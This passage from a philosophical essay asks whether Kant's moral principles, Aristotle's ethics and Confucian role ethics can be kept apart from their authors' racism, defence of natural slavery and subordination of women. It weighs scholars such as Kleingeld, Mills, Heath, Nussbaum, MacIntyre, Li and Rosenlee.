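Taken as stated, Kant's principles do contradict his acceptance of slavery. Kleingeld derives the contradiction partly from an essay on race that he published in the same year as the *Groundwork*:

1. All human races share the properties that are essential to human beings.
2. Rational nature is one of those properties.
3. No one may use a being with a rational nature merely as a means.
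4. To enslave people is to use them merely as means.
5. So no one may enslave people of any race.

McCabe and others conclude that Kant was an inconsistent egalitarian whose racism readers can set aside. Thomas Hill and Bernard Boxill defend a version of this view, arguing that Kant's racist beliefs are "separable parts" with no necessary connection to his basic ideas. Bernasconi compares the result to a Kant who has had liposuction, and complains that the "real Kant" of such accounts consists of whatever present-day Kantians find valuable. This is a little unfair to Hill and Boxill, who do offer a criterion, but he is right that theirs is not the only possible one. Hill and Boxill also discard Kant's theory of purposes in nature, though in 1795 the poet Hölderlin found the entire spirit of the system in it.

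Mills thought Kant was consistent. *Black Radical Kantianism*, reprinted in the *SGIR Review* in 2019, argues that Kant divided human beings into persons and "sub-persons", that only white men were persons in the full sense, and that the categorical imperative protected only them. Mills's main argument is that this is the more charitable reading. If Kant had meant his principle to cover everyone, he would have been contradicting himself so flagrantly that anyone "of the most minimal intelligence" would have noticed, as Mills put it in an earlier article. Mills thought it more plausible that one of the most systematic philosophers meant something narrower than he wrote.

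Aletta Jacobs's case shows that people can use a general word this narrowly. When the Dutch supreme court refused her the vote, it presumed that a general word excluded women unless the law expressly included them. According to Kleingeld, Canada's supreme court reached the same conclusion in a similar case. Modern readers usually presume the opposite, so they can easily misread an older text.

Kant's German does not settle the matter, although the philosopher Helga Varden has argued that it does. German has one word for a human being, *Mensch*, and another for a man, *Mann*, but Kleingeld finds that Kant does not use them consistently. Kant writes of human beings whose childhood wickedness continues into their "years of manhood", and according to a transcript of his geography lectures, he said that the Mandinka of West Africa can work in heat that no *Mensch* can endure.

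These examples show that readers cannot rely on the word alone, but they do not establish what Mills needs, a settled class of human beings whom Kant did not count as persons. Mills conceded that he had reconstructed this class and that Kant never openly described it. The 1785 essay on race is evidence against it. Ramsauer (2023), in *Kant’s Racism as a Philosophical Problem*, adds that Kant dismisses the idea of beings with duties but no rights, such as serfs and slaves, in the *Metaphysics of Morals* because they would be human beings without personality. That passage is weaker evidence than it looks, since Kant wrote it after 1795, when he may already have given up the racial ranking.

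Kleingeld thinks each side misses half of a real tension, which is that Kant worded his principles for everyone but applied them only to some people. She writes that it would be very odd to imagine him sincerely defending racism in his geography class in 1787 and sincerely defending equality before and after class. McCabe's readers may therefore forget that Kant never applied his principle equally. Readers who instead follow Mills and rewrite it as a rule for white men can no longer accuse Kant of violating his own principles. Kleingeld adds that Mills could not have built his own Kantianism on a principle restricted to white men.

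Mills has a reply to this last point. He wrote that he found Kant's principles attractive "once deracialized", and he separated what Kant meant from what people can now do with his ideas. His approach is coherent, but it weakens the separability claim, which requires the principles to survive intact. Modern Kantians who include everyone are holding Kant to what he wrote if Kleingeld is right, but if Mills is right about what Kant meant, they have replaced his principle with a better one in the same words.

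### What deletion misses

Even if the principle covers everyone, the theory Kant built around it may not. Kleingeld proposes four steps for people who want to use Kant's work without repeating his biases. They should research his views on sex and race, reveal the unstated assumptions that guided how he applied his principles, reconstruct how those assumptions shaped the theory, and remodel it where necessary.

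Domestic service shows what each step adds. Kant held that a servant must have agreed to the contract and may cancel it. The first step is to find out that he also placed women under the authority of a husband or male guardian. The second is to notice that he assumes the servant who cancels is a man. He mentioned female servants, but never said whether one could leave by her own decision or needed her guardian's approval. Reconstruction then shows that the theory has no rule for a guardian who unjustly refuses. A commentator who politely writes that Kant's servant may cancel "his or her" contract misstates Kant's view and hides this gap. The last step is to supply the missing rule, or perhaps to abolish guardianship.

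Unpaid housework is a larger gap of the same kind. Kleingeld thinks that leaving it to wives and servants affected how Kant separated private from public life and what he counted as work. It also affects his rule about voting. Kant denied the vote to passive citizens, who included "all women" and anyone who depends for food and protection on arrangements made by another person rather than on managing their own business. If an editor deleted "all women" and everything Kant wrote about female character, a wife who keeps house all day and lives on her husband's earnings would still fail the test of independence. The rule would then be neutral between the sexes, but as long as families divide their work in the usual way, it would exclude far more women than men.

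When Kant gave up his belief in white superiority, he also added a new branch to his theory of law, called cosmopolitan right. It gives legal standing to all human beings, including peoples without a state. Foreigners may present themselves to another people but have no right to enter. Their hosts may turn them away, without hostility, unless the foreigners would die as a result. Settling on land that others use requires a treaty concluded in good faith. Deleting his remarks about race would not have produced any of these rules. But his revision was incomplete, since he wrote nothing about what colonisers owed to the people they had already robbed, and he left the position of women in his theory unchanged.

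In the same essay, Mills described a society with a privileged race, the R1s, and a subordinated one, the R2s, and asked what respect for persons requires of each. Members of both groups owe respect to themselves, to their own group and to the other group, which makes six duties. Kant would have told everyone to resist inclinations that conflict with duty, but Mills argued that in such a society these inclinations differ between the groups. R1s have learned to look down on R2s, while many R2s have learned to defer to R1s and to despise themselves. An R2's duty of self-respect may therefore require her to unlearn a false history of her own people, and publicly asserting black pride can be a way of claiming equality. Applying the principle in a "colour-blind" way would treat the R1s, whose personhood nobody had questioned, as the standard case.

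Mills had to add a good deal to Kant to reach these conclusions, including an account of how racial domination works, but Kant's Formula of Humanity explains why contempt and self-contempt matter morally.

### Is the contradiction the right question?

Huaping Lu-Adler argues in *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023) that scholars should stop asking whether Kant contradicted himself. She thinks it matters most that Kant, a famous teacher, passed his racial views on to students and readers and so contributed to racist ideology. Even if he changed his mind, he could not have undone this alone. She also thinks there was no contradiction, because Kant's geography, anthropology and pure moral philosophy have different subjects. The geography deals with human beings as bodies in particular places, the anthropology deals with them as rational animals who can improve, and the pure moral philosophy treats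 them only as rational beings. A defence of slavery in one therefore cannot conflict with a principle in another.

In a 2024 review of the book, Kleingeld rejected this argument, I think rightly as a matter of logic. If the moral philosopher's "human being" is an abstraction from the geographer's, whatever is true of the first is also true of the second, just as whatever is true of all triangles is true of a triangle drawn in red ink. Kleingeld also points out that Kant's principle takes the form of a command because human beings have desires that tempt them to break it. A purely rational being would have no such desires and need no command.

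Kleingeld objects less to the emphasis on influence, but she thinks Lu-Adler applies it to only one side. Readers of the *Groundwork* who did not know Kant's lectures, or ignored them, took its principles as stated and used them against slavery and colonialism, and that influence is also part of his legacy. Neither philosopher measures the influence she describes. Lu-Adler considers it impossible to reconstruct, and Kleingeld's review mostly asserts the anti-racist influence. In any case, the question of influence cannot replace the question of contradiction, because people who want to use a principle still need to know what follows from it.

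Scholars also disagree about whether Kant changed his mind about race. Lu-Adler stresses that he never renounced his racial ranking, and she suspects that he turned against colonialism because it harmed Europe. She cites his remark that "the worst of this" was that the European states did not even profit from their violence. Kleingeld replies that Kant makes this remark directly after denouncing "horrifying" injustice to the colonised, and that opponents of slavery often added practical arguments for readers unmoved by moral ones. Kleingeld's most persuasive evidence is that Kant had justified colonial rule by claiming that other races could not govern themselves, but later hoped for a lawful union of all the peoples on earth.

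Gani (2025), in *Kant as Methodology*, asks why Kant, who had come to condemn slavery and followed the French Revolution closely, hardly engaged with the revolution in Haiti, where enslaved people freed themselves. The question is fair, but silence is weak evidence about anyone's reasons. Her larger claim is that Kant's universal wording and his racial ranking depended on each other. On her account, he could leave race out of his moral philosophy because he had already excluded non-white people as moral agents in his geography and anthropology. This might explain why he saw no need to mention race there, but it does not show that the principle needs the ranking, since anyone who rejects the earlier exclusion can keep the Formula of Humanity unchanged.

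### From equal dignity to equal rights

Ramsauer raises a more serious difficulty for anyone who relies on the principle alone. He calls Kant a "consistent formal egalitarian", who sincerely ascribed equal dignity to everyone but understood dignity so abstractly that the idea was almost useless against racism. Mills thought Kant's racial ranking determined who counted as a person, whereas Ramsauer thinks Kant could grant that everyone was a person and still rank them, because so little follows from personhood.

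Ramsauer's best evidence concerns women. After denying them the vote, Kant considered the objection that their dependence conflicted with their equality and rejected it, writing that such dependence was "in no way opposed to their freedom and equality as human beings". Ramsauer adds that defenders cannot dismiss the passage as another lapse without assuming what they need to prove, that equal dignity entails equal rights. They can answer that Kant was uneasy about it, since he admitted that the idea of a passive citizen seems to contradict the concept of a citizen, though he still kept the idea.

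Ramsauer is less convincing on slavery. He reads the remark that some races "serve only" as slaves as a claim about what they are good at, which leaves open whether anyone may enslave them, and he cites a note from the 1770s in which Kant wrote that ruling people as slaves must one day end. The lectures on buying and seizing Africans are hard to read so generously. But Ramsauer agrees that no one can treat a person as a living tool and also as an end. The principle therefore excludes slavery, including the kind Aristotle defended, provided people accept that the enslaved are persons.

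Kant's principle excludes much less hierarchy in political rights. Ramsauer has two objections to relying on the natural response, which is to correct Kant's false beliefs about other races and about women. It lets racists present their views as a legitimate hypothesis and keep calling for more research. It also assumes that rights should depend on ability, a moral claim that Kant's principle neither clearly supports nor clearly rules out. He finds the same problem in the work of the political theorist Charles Beitz. If "treat people as equals" is abstract enough for everyone to accept, people will disagree about which institutions it requires, and if it is specific enough to settle that, they will disagree about the principle instead.

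But "almost useless" is too strong. If a law grants a right to men, a woman who wants the right has to get the law changed. If it grants the right to everyone, she can claim it at once, and anyone who refuses her must give a reason that she can challenge. Kant gave bad reasons, based on claims about nature. General wording puts the burden of argument on the people who want to exclude someone, but they can still refuse to admit that they have lost, as Jacobs found in court.

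Kant's career suggests that a universal principle excludes hierarchy only if other beliefs change too. He held the same supreme principle from 1785 onward, and for about ten years he also ranked both races and sexes. If Kleingeld is right about the 1790s, Kant then gave up the racial ranking because he had come to think that men of every race could govern themselves. He never came to think this of women, and they remained passive citizens under the same principle.

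## Can Aristotle's ethics do without natural slavery?

Modern Kantians can appeal to a principle that Kant worded to apply to everyone. Aristotle's followers can't find such a principle in his work, because he never claimed that all human beings have equal worth. They mostly want to keep his account of virtue and the good life in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Whether they can is a question of how much that account depends on his claims in the *Politics* about who should rule whom.

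### The argument of the *Politics*

Aristotle argues for natural slavery in chapters 4 to 7 of the first book, and he returns to slaves, along with women and children, in chapters 12 and 13. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Wherever parts make up a single whole, one part naturally rules and another obeys, and both are better off for it.
2. In a human being, the part that should rule is reason, which deliberates about what to do.
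3. Some people can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves.
4. So they stand to people who can deliberate as the body stands to the soul.
5. So it is just, and better for them, to be the slaves of such people.
6. A free woman can deliberate, but her deliberation is "without authority", and a child's is immature.
7. So a husband should rule his wife and a father his children, though not as a master rules slaves.
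8. Each person needs as much virtue as his or her role requires.
9. So men, women, children and slaves have different virtues.

Aristotle supports premise 1 with four examples: the soul rules the body, reason rules the appetites, people rule tame animals (which are safer for it), and the male rules the female. The last example assumes a hierarchy that he ought to be arguing for, so it will persuade only readers who already accept male rule.

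Aristotle's separate case for the rule of husbands is thin. He writes that citizens in a constitutional state take turns at ruling because their natures are equal. He compares a husband's rule to this kind of government, but adds that the husband never gives up his turn, because the male is by nature fitter to command. Scholars dispute what he meant by saying that a woman's deliberation lacks authority. He may have thought that her feelings overrule it, or he may have meant only that men in Greek households didn't listen to her.

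Aristotle's step to different virtues is also odd because it takes permanent rule for granted. Socrates had held that courage and justice are the same in a man and a woman. Aristotle objects that if ruler and subject both needed a noble nature, there would be no reason why one should always rule and the other always obey. He raises a good question, but rather than doubt the rule, he concludes that their natures must differ. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), his book on Greek ethical ideas, Bernard Williams noticed the same habit. He thought Aristotle defended slavery and the rule of husbands in much the same way, by assuming that someone had to fill each role and adding that "nature provides the casting" (quoted in the Philobiblon blog post *Women and the ancient Greeks*).

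The worst gap is between steps 4 and 5. A person who cannot deliberate needs someone else's judgement, but a guardian acting for that person's good could provide it. A slave works for the master's good, and Aristotle admits that any benefit to the slave is incidental. So even if premise 3 were true of somebody, it would not follow that anyone could justly own that person.

### Who was a natural slave?

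Premise 3 is a factual claim, but it is hard to say whom Aristotle thought it described. Heath (2008) notes in *Aristotle on natural slavery* that Aristotle credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and the Babylonians with good astronomy, and knew that the Persian king Xerxes had organised an invasion of Greece. On Heath's reading, Aristotle also thought that non-Greeks in general were natural slaves, so he cannot have meant that natural slaves are unable to reason.

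Heath concludes that Aristotle's natural slaves lack "global" deliberation, the ability to fit a decision into an overall view of how to live well. Suppose I want to help a hungry stranger and the nearest food belongs to someone else. A good deliberator sees that taking it would be theft and looks for another way to help. On this reading, a natural slave may be extremely intelligent and can work out how to reach a particular goal, but he cannot consider what else matters while he does it.

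Aristotle had a theory of why this happens, which Heath pieces together from a passage on climate. In this theory, the cold of northern Europe makes people spirited but rash, the heat of Asia makes them clever but timid, and the Greeks, who live in between, have the right balance. Spirit is the source of anger, fear and affection, and too much or too little of it disrupts practical thinking. Heath remarks that the theory makes him, a northern European, a natural slave. He also mentions an experiment that may help explain why Aristotle believed the theory. Participants knew that their superior and subordinate roles were randomly assigned, but the roles still biased how they saw one another's traits.

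Borçin (2024), in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*, thinks Heath makes the impairment too mild. Aristotle says that the slave lacks the deliberative part of the soul "completely", and since craftsmen deliberate too, a natural slave could hardly excel at a craft. Borçin describes the natural slave as fully human and able to survive without a master, but with an inborn and permanent weakness in every kind of reasoning. She therefore denies that Aristotle put most non-Greeks in this class. In the passages on climate, he only compares them with Greeks, calling them "more slavish".

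Each of them can cite a text that is awkward for the other. The word "completely" is hard for Heath to explain. But early in the *Politics*, Aristotle describes the barbarians as a community of slaves with no natural ruler among them, which doesn't sound like a remark about a few unfortunate individuals. Public Seminar, a magazine site, claims that Aristotle's views contain no hint of racism, because he rejects both conquest and foreign birth as grounds for slavery. He does reject conquest, since a war may be unjust. The claim about foreigners is too generous, given the climate theory, although Borçin allows that the children of slaves might grow up capable in a better climate.

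The disagreement exposes a difficulty in the theory itself. A severe impairment would be too rare to justify the slavery that Aristotle saw around him, while one mild enough to cover Persian generals and Egyptian mathematicians no longer seems a reason for anyone to own them. Wayne Ambler, whom Borçin quotes, suggested that real people rarely or never meet the criteria, and that the criteria may not even be coherent. They require someone who is human but as far below his master as an animal is, and who has no craft but is useful. Some readers think that Aristotle planted these contradictions as a hidden criticism of slavery, but if so, the criticism is very hard to detect. Nor could a master have applied the criteria, because nobody can see a soul and Aristotle admits that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men.

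Jill Frank offers a gentler reading, in which natural slaves are born with the same capacity for reason as everyone else but consistently fail to use it. If she were right, nobody would have to remain a natural slave, and the hierarchy would become a criticism of how some people live. Borçin replies that Aristotle says some people are marked out for subjection "from birth", and this wording supports Borçin's objection.

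*Aristotle's Scientific Inquiry into Natural Slavery* (Karbowski 2013) argues that Aristotle follows the scientific method of his own *Posterior Analytics*. An inquirer first works out what a name means, without assuming that the thing exists, and then finds out whether it does. In chapter 4, Aristotle defines the natural slave as a human being who by nature belongs to another, and in chapter 5 he asks whether there are any. He had asked the same question about the void in the *Physics* and decided that there was none. Modern Aristotelians can therefore use his own method to argue that he should have reached the same verdict about natural slaves.

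### What falls with the natural slave

The function argument, on which the *Nicomachean Ethics* rests, is unaffected if there are no natural slaves. Aristotle reasons that just as a good flute-player is one who plays well, a good human life must consist in doing well whatever is characteristic of human beings. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, so he settles on activity of the soul in accordance with reason, or at least "not without" it. To live well is to do this virtuously over a complete life. Borçin suspects that Aristotle added "not without reason" to include people with lesser rational powers, such as slaves. If so, rejecting natural slavery makes the phrase less necessary but doesn't undermine the argument.

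Aristotle's account of virtue as something people achieve also stands, and it now includes the people he excluded. Heath reconstructs the reasoning that excluded slaves: living well requires acting virtuously, which requires deliberate choice, which requires deliberation. Once we grant that enslaved people can deliberate, then on this reasoning only their enslavement keeps them from living well.

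Without natural slavery, Aristotle has no defence of slavery, and it is wrong by the standards of his own ethics. In the *Ethics* he calls a master's rule tyrannical because it serves the master's benefit, and he says that master and slave have no more in common than a craftsman and his tool. In the *Politics* he says that slavery benefits both. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, reconciles the passages by distinguishing a benefit that two people have in common from the single benefit that a whole shares with its parts. On this reading, the slave benefits as the master's hand does, because he is a part of the master. Lockwood himself finds it problematic to apply this distinction to two human beings. Even if it works, it applies only to natural slaves, since Aristotle says that master and slave have no friendship or common interest where slavery rests on law and force alone.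 If there are no natural slaves, all slavery is of that kind. Aristotle's view of the good life then helps to explain what is wrong with slavery, and a talk on the site Technology and Society recommends him for this purpose despite his defence of natural slavery.

Removing natural slavery from Aristotle's ethics leaves his other hierarchies in place. Wives remain subject to their husbands because that ranking rests on the claim that males are fitter to command. The separate virtues for men and women lose their support only if a reader rejects that claim too. Manual workers also remain excluded from citizenship. Aristotle says that the artisan has "a special and separate slavery", but that nobody is a shoemaker by nature. He excluded artisans because of their work, so proving that everyone is born with the same abilities would not make artisans citizens.

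Slaves considerably outnumbered male citizens in Athens, according to 1000-Word Philosophy, and their labour gave the elite time for politics and contemplation. Heath thinks this is why Aristotle needed natural slaves. If nobody were a slave, everyone would have to do their own work, and nobody would have the leisure to cultivate virtue. But enslaving people who were not slaves by nature would be unjust, and unjust people do not live well. Without natural slaves, then, Aristotle's good life would be either unattainable or unjust. Since he believed that nature does nothing in vain, he could expect natural slaves to exist.

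A modern Aristotelian has several ways to do without slavery. Aristotle says that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and machines now do much of the work slaves did. People can share the rest, so that everyone has some leisure. It would be better still to deny that manual work spoils character. Nurses and builders need patience, fairness and good judgement as much as politicians do. Aristotle despised some trades partly because they ruin the body, but that is an objection to bad working conditions, not a reason to exclude the workers.

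### Necessary or just?

Williams thought that most Greeks never tried to justify slavery. They saw it as a catastrophe for the person enslaved, and a few said outright that it was unjust. Philobiblon's *A moral test*, another post on *Shame and Necessity*, reproduces an ancient passage quoted in the book, whose speaker says that no one was ever born a slave by nature and that chance enslaves the body. But the Greeks could not imagine the life they valued without slaves, so they hoped to escape enslavement themselves and mostly did not ask whether the institution was just. Aristotle, the exception, did try to justify it. Williams judged his attempt a disaster and wrote, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that "if there is something worse than accepting slavery, it consists in defending it".

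If Williams is right, Greek ethics as a whole was easier to separate from slavery than Aristotle's theory suggests. The Greeks already had the ideas they needed to see that slavery was unjust, but their economic dependence on it kept them from using those ideas. A change of doctrine would not have removed that dependence. The theory of natural slavery would also be a late addition to Greek thought, made by a philosopher who felt he had to address whether slavery was just.

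A reviewer in the London Review of Books accepted the history but asked what idea of justice would have shown the Greeks that slavery was wrong. Williams called slavery arbitrary and violent, and the reviewer wanted to know why that makes it unjust. Aristotle comes closer to an answer. To justify slavery, he had to claim that some people lack the capacity to reason and govern themselves. This suggests that slavery is unjust because everyone has that capacity, at least to some degree, and slavery takes away the freedom to use it. On this view, Aristotle had the right standard but wrongly believed that some people did not meet it.

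This is a good point against Williams, although it credits Aristotle with something he didn't intend. It is also the most hopeful argument for separating his ethics from slavery, because the reason for condemning slavery would then come from Aristotle himself.

### Worth that people have to earn

Callard doubts that any such rescue can work, because she thinks Aristotle's inegalitarianism "runs deep". She compares it with Descartes's view that animals are automata without souls, which follows directly from the way he divided mind from matter. In the same way, she argues, Aristotle's rankings follow from his belief that people acquire their worth by becoming virtuous. She writes that Aristotle thought "there was no umbrella" of human dignity, whereas other thinkers believed in one but left some group out.

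Achievement matters less than this implies, at least for slavery. Aristotle complains that many free people drift through life without purpose, and he calls some of them slavish, but Borçin points out that he does not conclude they are natural slaves. They have wasted their capacity for reason, but having it still protects them from enslavement. Aristotle also recognised a few obligations to people as human beings, which Heath collects, but these did not give slaves a general right to freedom. He allowed friendship with a slave as a human being, though not as a slave, and he thought it wrong to hunt human beings for food or sacrifice. On Heath's reading, a master who promised a slave freedom for good service and then refused it would also be acting unjustly.

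Callard could answer that someone can escape slavery, as the shoemaker does, and still be far from receiving equal respect. Aristotle did think that cities should distribute honours and offices according to merit, so her argument is sound for political standing. It is less convincing as proof that his philosophy is incompatible with human rights. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished the respect that people earn by their character from the respect that everyone is owed as a person. Someone can accept Aristotle's view of what makes a character admirable and still hold that people with bad characters have rights. But that person needs a basis for those rights, and the only likely one in Aristotle is the capacity to reason.

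### Disability and the modern repairs

That basis fails the people who most need it. Modern readers usually remove natural slavery from Aristotle's ethics by pointing out, correctly, that the people the Greeks enslaved could deliberate as well as their masters. But this leaves in place his ranking of people by rational capacity, on which anyone who really could not deliberate should live under another person's rule and could never live well. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities will never be able to plan a life. What Aristotle falsely said of slaves may be nearly true of them, so they would take the slaves' place at the bottom of the ranking. He showed little sympathy here, recommending a law against rearing deformed infants.

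Some modern scholars say that Aristotle considers natural slaves "subhuman" because their reason is impaired. Heath fairly objects that Aristotle always calls them human, and that the scholars themselves infer subhumanity from a cognitive disability. But even on Heath's reading, Aristotle thinks that such people cannot live worthwhile lives on their own.

Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse rebuilt Aristotle's ethics on the idea that one judges a living thing by how its kind lives. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot calls a wolf defective if it eats with the pack but does not join the hunt, and she argues that human beings who break promises are defective in a similar way, because people cannot live well together without trust. Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), asks whether a character trait helps people to survive, raise children, enjoy life and live in groups, in the rational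 way characteristic of human beings. She simply regards Aristotle as wrong about slaves and women. She is entitled to that view, but the method she shares with Foot does not prove it by itself. Heath observes that Aristotle treated the natural slave as a category of human, much as the worker is a category of bee. If human beings did come in such castes, we would judge each caste by its own standard under Foot's method. The method excludes natural slavery because of a very well established biological fact, that human beings have no such castes.

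Disability is harder for them. Foot confines moral judgement to the will, so on her view nobody is a worse person for being unable to reason or to walk. But she still has to describe such a person as falling short of the human norm, and what others owe that person doesn't follow from a theory of what makes human beings good.

Martha Nussbaum begins with what people are owed. She took from Aristotle the idea that a political community exists to let its members live well, and turned it into a list of capabilities, among them bodily health, practical reason and friendship, that a just society must secure for every citizen up to a minimum level. Nobody has to earn these by becoming virtuous, which answers Callard's objection. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) Nussbaum applied the same list to people with severe disabilities and allowed guardians to exercise some capabilities on their behalf. She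 uses one list for everyone because a separate list would make it too easy to offer disabled people less. But some lives fall short of that list however well they go, and she doubted that a person in a permanent vegetative state still has a human life at all. Her theory still gives disabled people claims on others that Aristotle's never did, though it goes well beyond him by grounding those claims in a dignity that includes human need as well as reason.

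Alasdair MacIntyre saw the difficulty in magnanimity, one of Aristotle's central virtues. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the magnanimous man deserves great honour and knows it. He is ashamed to accept a favour, because the giver is the superior, and he repays it with a larger one. He remembers the favours he has done and forgets those he has received. He will not arrange his life around anyone but a friend, since that would be slavish. Aristotle was ranking individuals by merit here, so a hierarchy of groups isn't part of the concept's meaning, as it is with "uppity". But only someone served by others could keep believing that he depends on nobody, and the slave is his example of what to avoid. Aristotle called magnanimity a kind of crown of the virtues, so removing it changes the ethics considerably.

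In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre argued that Aristotle's magnanimous man is under an illusion of self-sufficiency, since everyone begins life helpless and most people end it needing care. Drawing on Thomas Aquinas, he replaced magnanimity with virtues of "acknowledged dependence", such as gratitude and a generosity that does not calculate returns. On this view, disability is a matter of degree, and everyone is somewhere on the scale at every age. This is the best of the repairs on this point because it changes the ideal itself instead of just adding disabled people as an exception. But it does not remove the ranking completely, because MacIntyre still thought that a good upbringing aims to produce independent practical reasoners, which some people will never become.

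In *Burdened Virtues* (2005), Lisa Tessman examines what oppression does to character. She keeps Aristotle's view that circumstances shape character, but concludes from it that subjection can damage people who would otherwise have done well. Those who resist it may need what she calls "burdened" virtues, traits such as lasting anger that help the struggle but make their own lives worse. She also denies that people can flourish while indifferent to the suffering that supports their comfort. If she is right, the Athenian gentleman with his slaves and his leisure was not living well, contrary to what Aristotle thought. Her account suits disabled people who are held back by other people's arrangements, as when employers refuse to hire them. It applies less well to a person who could not deliberate under any arrangements, and talk of "damage" can easily become another way of looking down on people,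 a danger she recognised.

Disabled people need Aristotelians to give a better answer to the gap between steps 4 and 5 of the original argument. Aristotle had the materials for one. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he says that a father's rule over his sons resembles a king's because the father is concerned for them, whereas a master looks to his own benefit. So if a person cannot deliberate, someone else should do it for her sake, but it doesn't follow that anyone may own her or that her life is worth less. The comparison with a father is still inadequate, because a disabled adult is not a child and usually has wishes of her own. MacIntyre came closer when he wrote that the person who speaks for her should be a friend who knows her well enough to say what she would have said.

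## Can Confucian roles be kept without patriarchy?

Confucians have always assumed that everyone depends on other people, a point MacIntyre had to defend against Aristotle. In Confucian ethics, people begin life as somebody's child and become good by learning to treat particular people well, starting with their parents, then brothers and sisters, a spouse, friends and rulers. A modern Confucian therefore has no ideal of self-sufficiency to give up. But because people learn to be good by filling these roles, Confucians cannot treat the subordination of wives as a detail.

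### What the roles were, and when

In the *Analects*, the record of his sayings, Confucius explains *ren* in several ways, including as loving others and as overcoming oneself and returning to *li*. Herr (2003), in *Is Confucianism Compatible with Care Ethics?*, connects these two explanations. *Li* includes the shared standards of conduct for each role, and people express *ren* by meeting them. A son shows love for his father in how he serves him, buries him and honours him afterwards. Herr thinks *ren* comes first, because Confucius asked what a person without it had to do with *li*, and he sometimes preferred a newer custom that was closer to its spirit.

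Mencius, who developed Confucius's teaching in the fourth century BC, listed five relations, each with its own norm: father and son, ruler and subject, husband and wife, older and younger, and friends. Fathers and sons owe each other affection, friends owe each other trust, and husband and wife should observe "distinction". In practice, distinction meant that a wife worked inside the household (*nei*) and her husband outside it (*wai*), where advanced schooling and government posts were.

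Some of the ranking of women below men dates from early in the Confucian tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gender in Confucian Philosophy* (2023), Mencius called compliance the proper course for married women. King Wu, an earlier ruler, had boasted of ten able ministers, but Confucius did not count the one who was a woman. In the *Record of Rites*, which scholars of the Han dynasty (206 BC to AD 220) compiled from material of disputed age, a woman follows her father, then her husband and then her son.

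The "three bonds" date from the Han dynasty. Dong Zhongshu, a philosopher of the second century BC, singled out three relationships and taught that ruler should dominate subject, father should dominate son, and husband should dominate wife, as heaven dominates earth. Official honours for widows who refused to remarry also began under the Han and peaked under the Qing, the last dynasty, when the state paid for shrines to these widows. Footbinding had no basis in the Confucian texts.

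### Was patriarchy a later addition?

Li (1994), in *The Confucian Concept of Jen and the Feminist Ethics of Care*, argued that the oppression of women is not essential to Confucian ethics. His first argument is that Confucianism already existed when Mencius died, before the doctrine that a husband is his wife's "bond". Dong Zhongshu later took that doctrine from a theory of two cosmic forces, the active yang and the yielding yin. Li concluded that Confucians can drop it and go back to the founders.

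Li found few remarks about women in the early texts. Confucius complained that young women and petty men are hard to deal with, which Li attributes to the prejudice of the time. Mencius gives Li's case more support. He thought that men and women should avoid touching outside marriage, but that compassion requires a man to break this rule and pull his drowning sister-in-law out of the water by whatever means he can.

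But Li dates the problem too late, since Mencius advised wives to be compliant long before Dong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Li-Hsiang Lisa Rosenlee also doubts that yin and yang explain much of the hierarchy between the sexes, because they complement each other and apply to many other things. She traces the hierarchy to the division between inner and outer spheres. If she is right, Dong supplied a theory for a hierarchy that already existed, and removing the theory would not remove the hierarchy.

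Aristotle based the rule of husbands on a claim about women's minds, but Rosenlee finds no doctrine of inborn female inferiority in the early Confucian texts. Confucius said that people are alike by nature and that habits set them apart. The nearest thing to an argument from ability is a line in the *Record of Rites* about husbands leading by wisdom. This helps modern Confucians, who have no such doctrine to retract. But it also means that no discovery about women's abilities would have refuted the hierarchy. Someone who applies the removal test to the early texts finds no false premise to delete, only the assignment of roles itself.

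Li's second argument would work even if the founders did hold restrictive views. He compares them with the Athenians, who believed in democracy but kept slaves out of it. If the Athenians had let slaves take part, he argues, they would have kept their principle and only widened its "application domain". Confucians can likewise extend *ren* to women, whom earlier Confucians left out, without changing the concept.

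The comparison with democracy is weaker than it looks, because giving slaves the vote gives them a share in ruling, while extending *ren* to women need not change who has power. Confucians urged kings to look after their subjects as they would a newborn child, without concluding that the subjects should rule. A husband could likewise show his wife every kindness and still make all the decisions. Women need to be able to practise *ren* as fully as men do, not only receive it.

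### Can a woman be a *junzi*?

One contributor to *Confucianism and Sexism* believed that the word *junzi* refers only to men. The word originally meant a lord's son, so it also referred to rank. Confucius used it mainly for people of good character, so Confucians have already removed one hierarchy from it. Whether its meaning still excludes women depends on how people spoke about women who clearly had the qualities of a *junzi*.

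Some women served as scholars and teachers at the Chinese imperial court. Ban Zhao (about AD 45 to 117) completed the official history of the Han after her brother's death, though the emperor who summoned her to write it did not give her the official title. She also taught ten male colleagues in the imperial library and advised the empress dowager who ruled for an infant emperor. About seven hundred years later, another emperor appointed two sisters, Song Ruoxin and Song Ruozhao, as court scholars, and they taught princes as well as princesses. Ban Zhao also connected *ren* with women. In her *Admonitions for Women*, she wrote that the four womanly virtues were easy to attain, citing Confucius's remark that *ren* is at hand for anyone who desires it.

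Men withheld a title or an office from women in some of these cases, but not all. This suggests that the restriction lay more in the positions open to women than in the meaning of the words for virtue. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in none of these cases did anyone call a woman a *junzi* or refuse to.

Critics have a better argument from what a *junzi* does. Confucians expect moral cultivation to spread outward, from oneself to one's family, the state and the world. Confucius left his family and spent years travelling between courts to advise rulers and gather students. A woman who could not hold office and needed a special justification to travel could not follow his example. So even if the word never excluded women, it described a life that very few of them could lead. Rosenlee points out that these limits conflict with the ideal itself. Confucius said that a *junzi* is not a vessel,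 a thing with one fixed use, but the inner sphere confined a wife to managing the household.

### Deference, care and reciprocity

Li thought Confucianism and feminism were compatible mainly because *ren* resembles care as the feminist writers Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings described it in the 1980s. Both are ideals of responding to particular people, with little reliance on general principles, and both Confucius and Noddings let people care most for those closest to them.

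Herr replied that Confucian ethics and care ethics look less alike once *li* (ritual propriety) is considered. Noddings wants the carer to take in the other person's feelings and lower the barriers between them, whereas *li* keeps a respectful distance. In Confucian societies, for example, custom forbade a father and son to smoke or drink together face to face. The duties also fall mostly on the subordinate. The early texts contain much about what children owe their parents and very little about what parents owe their children.

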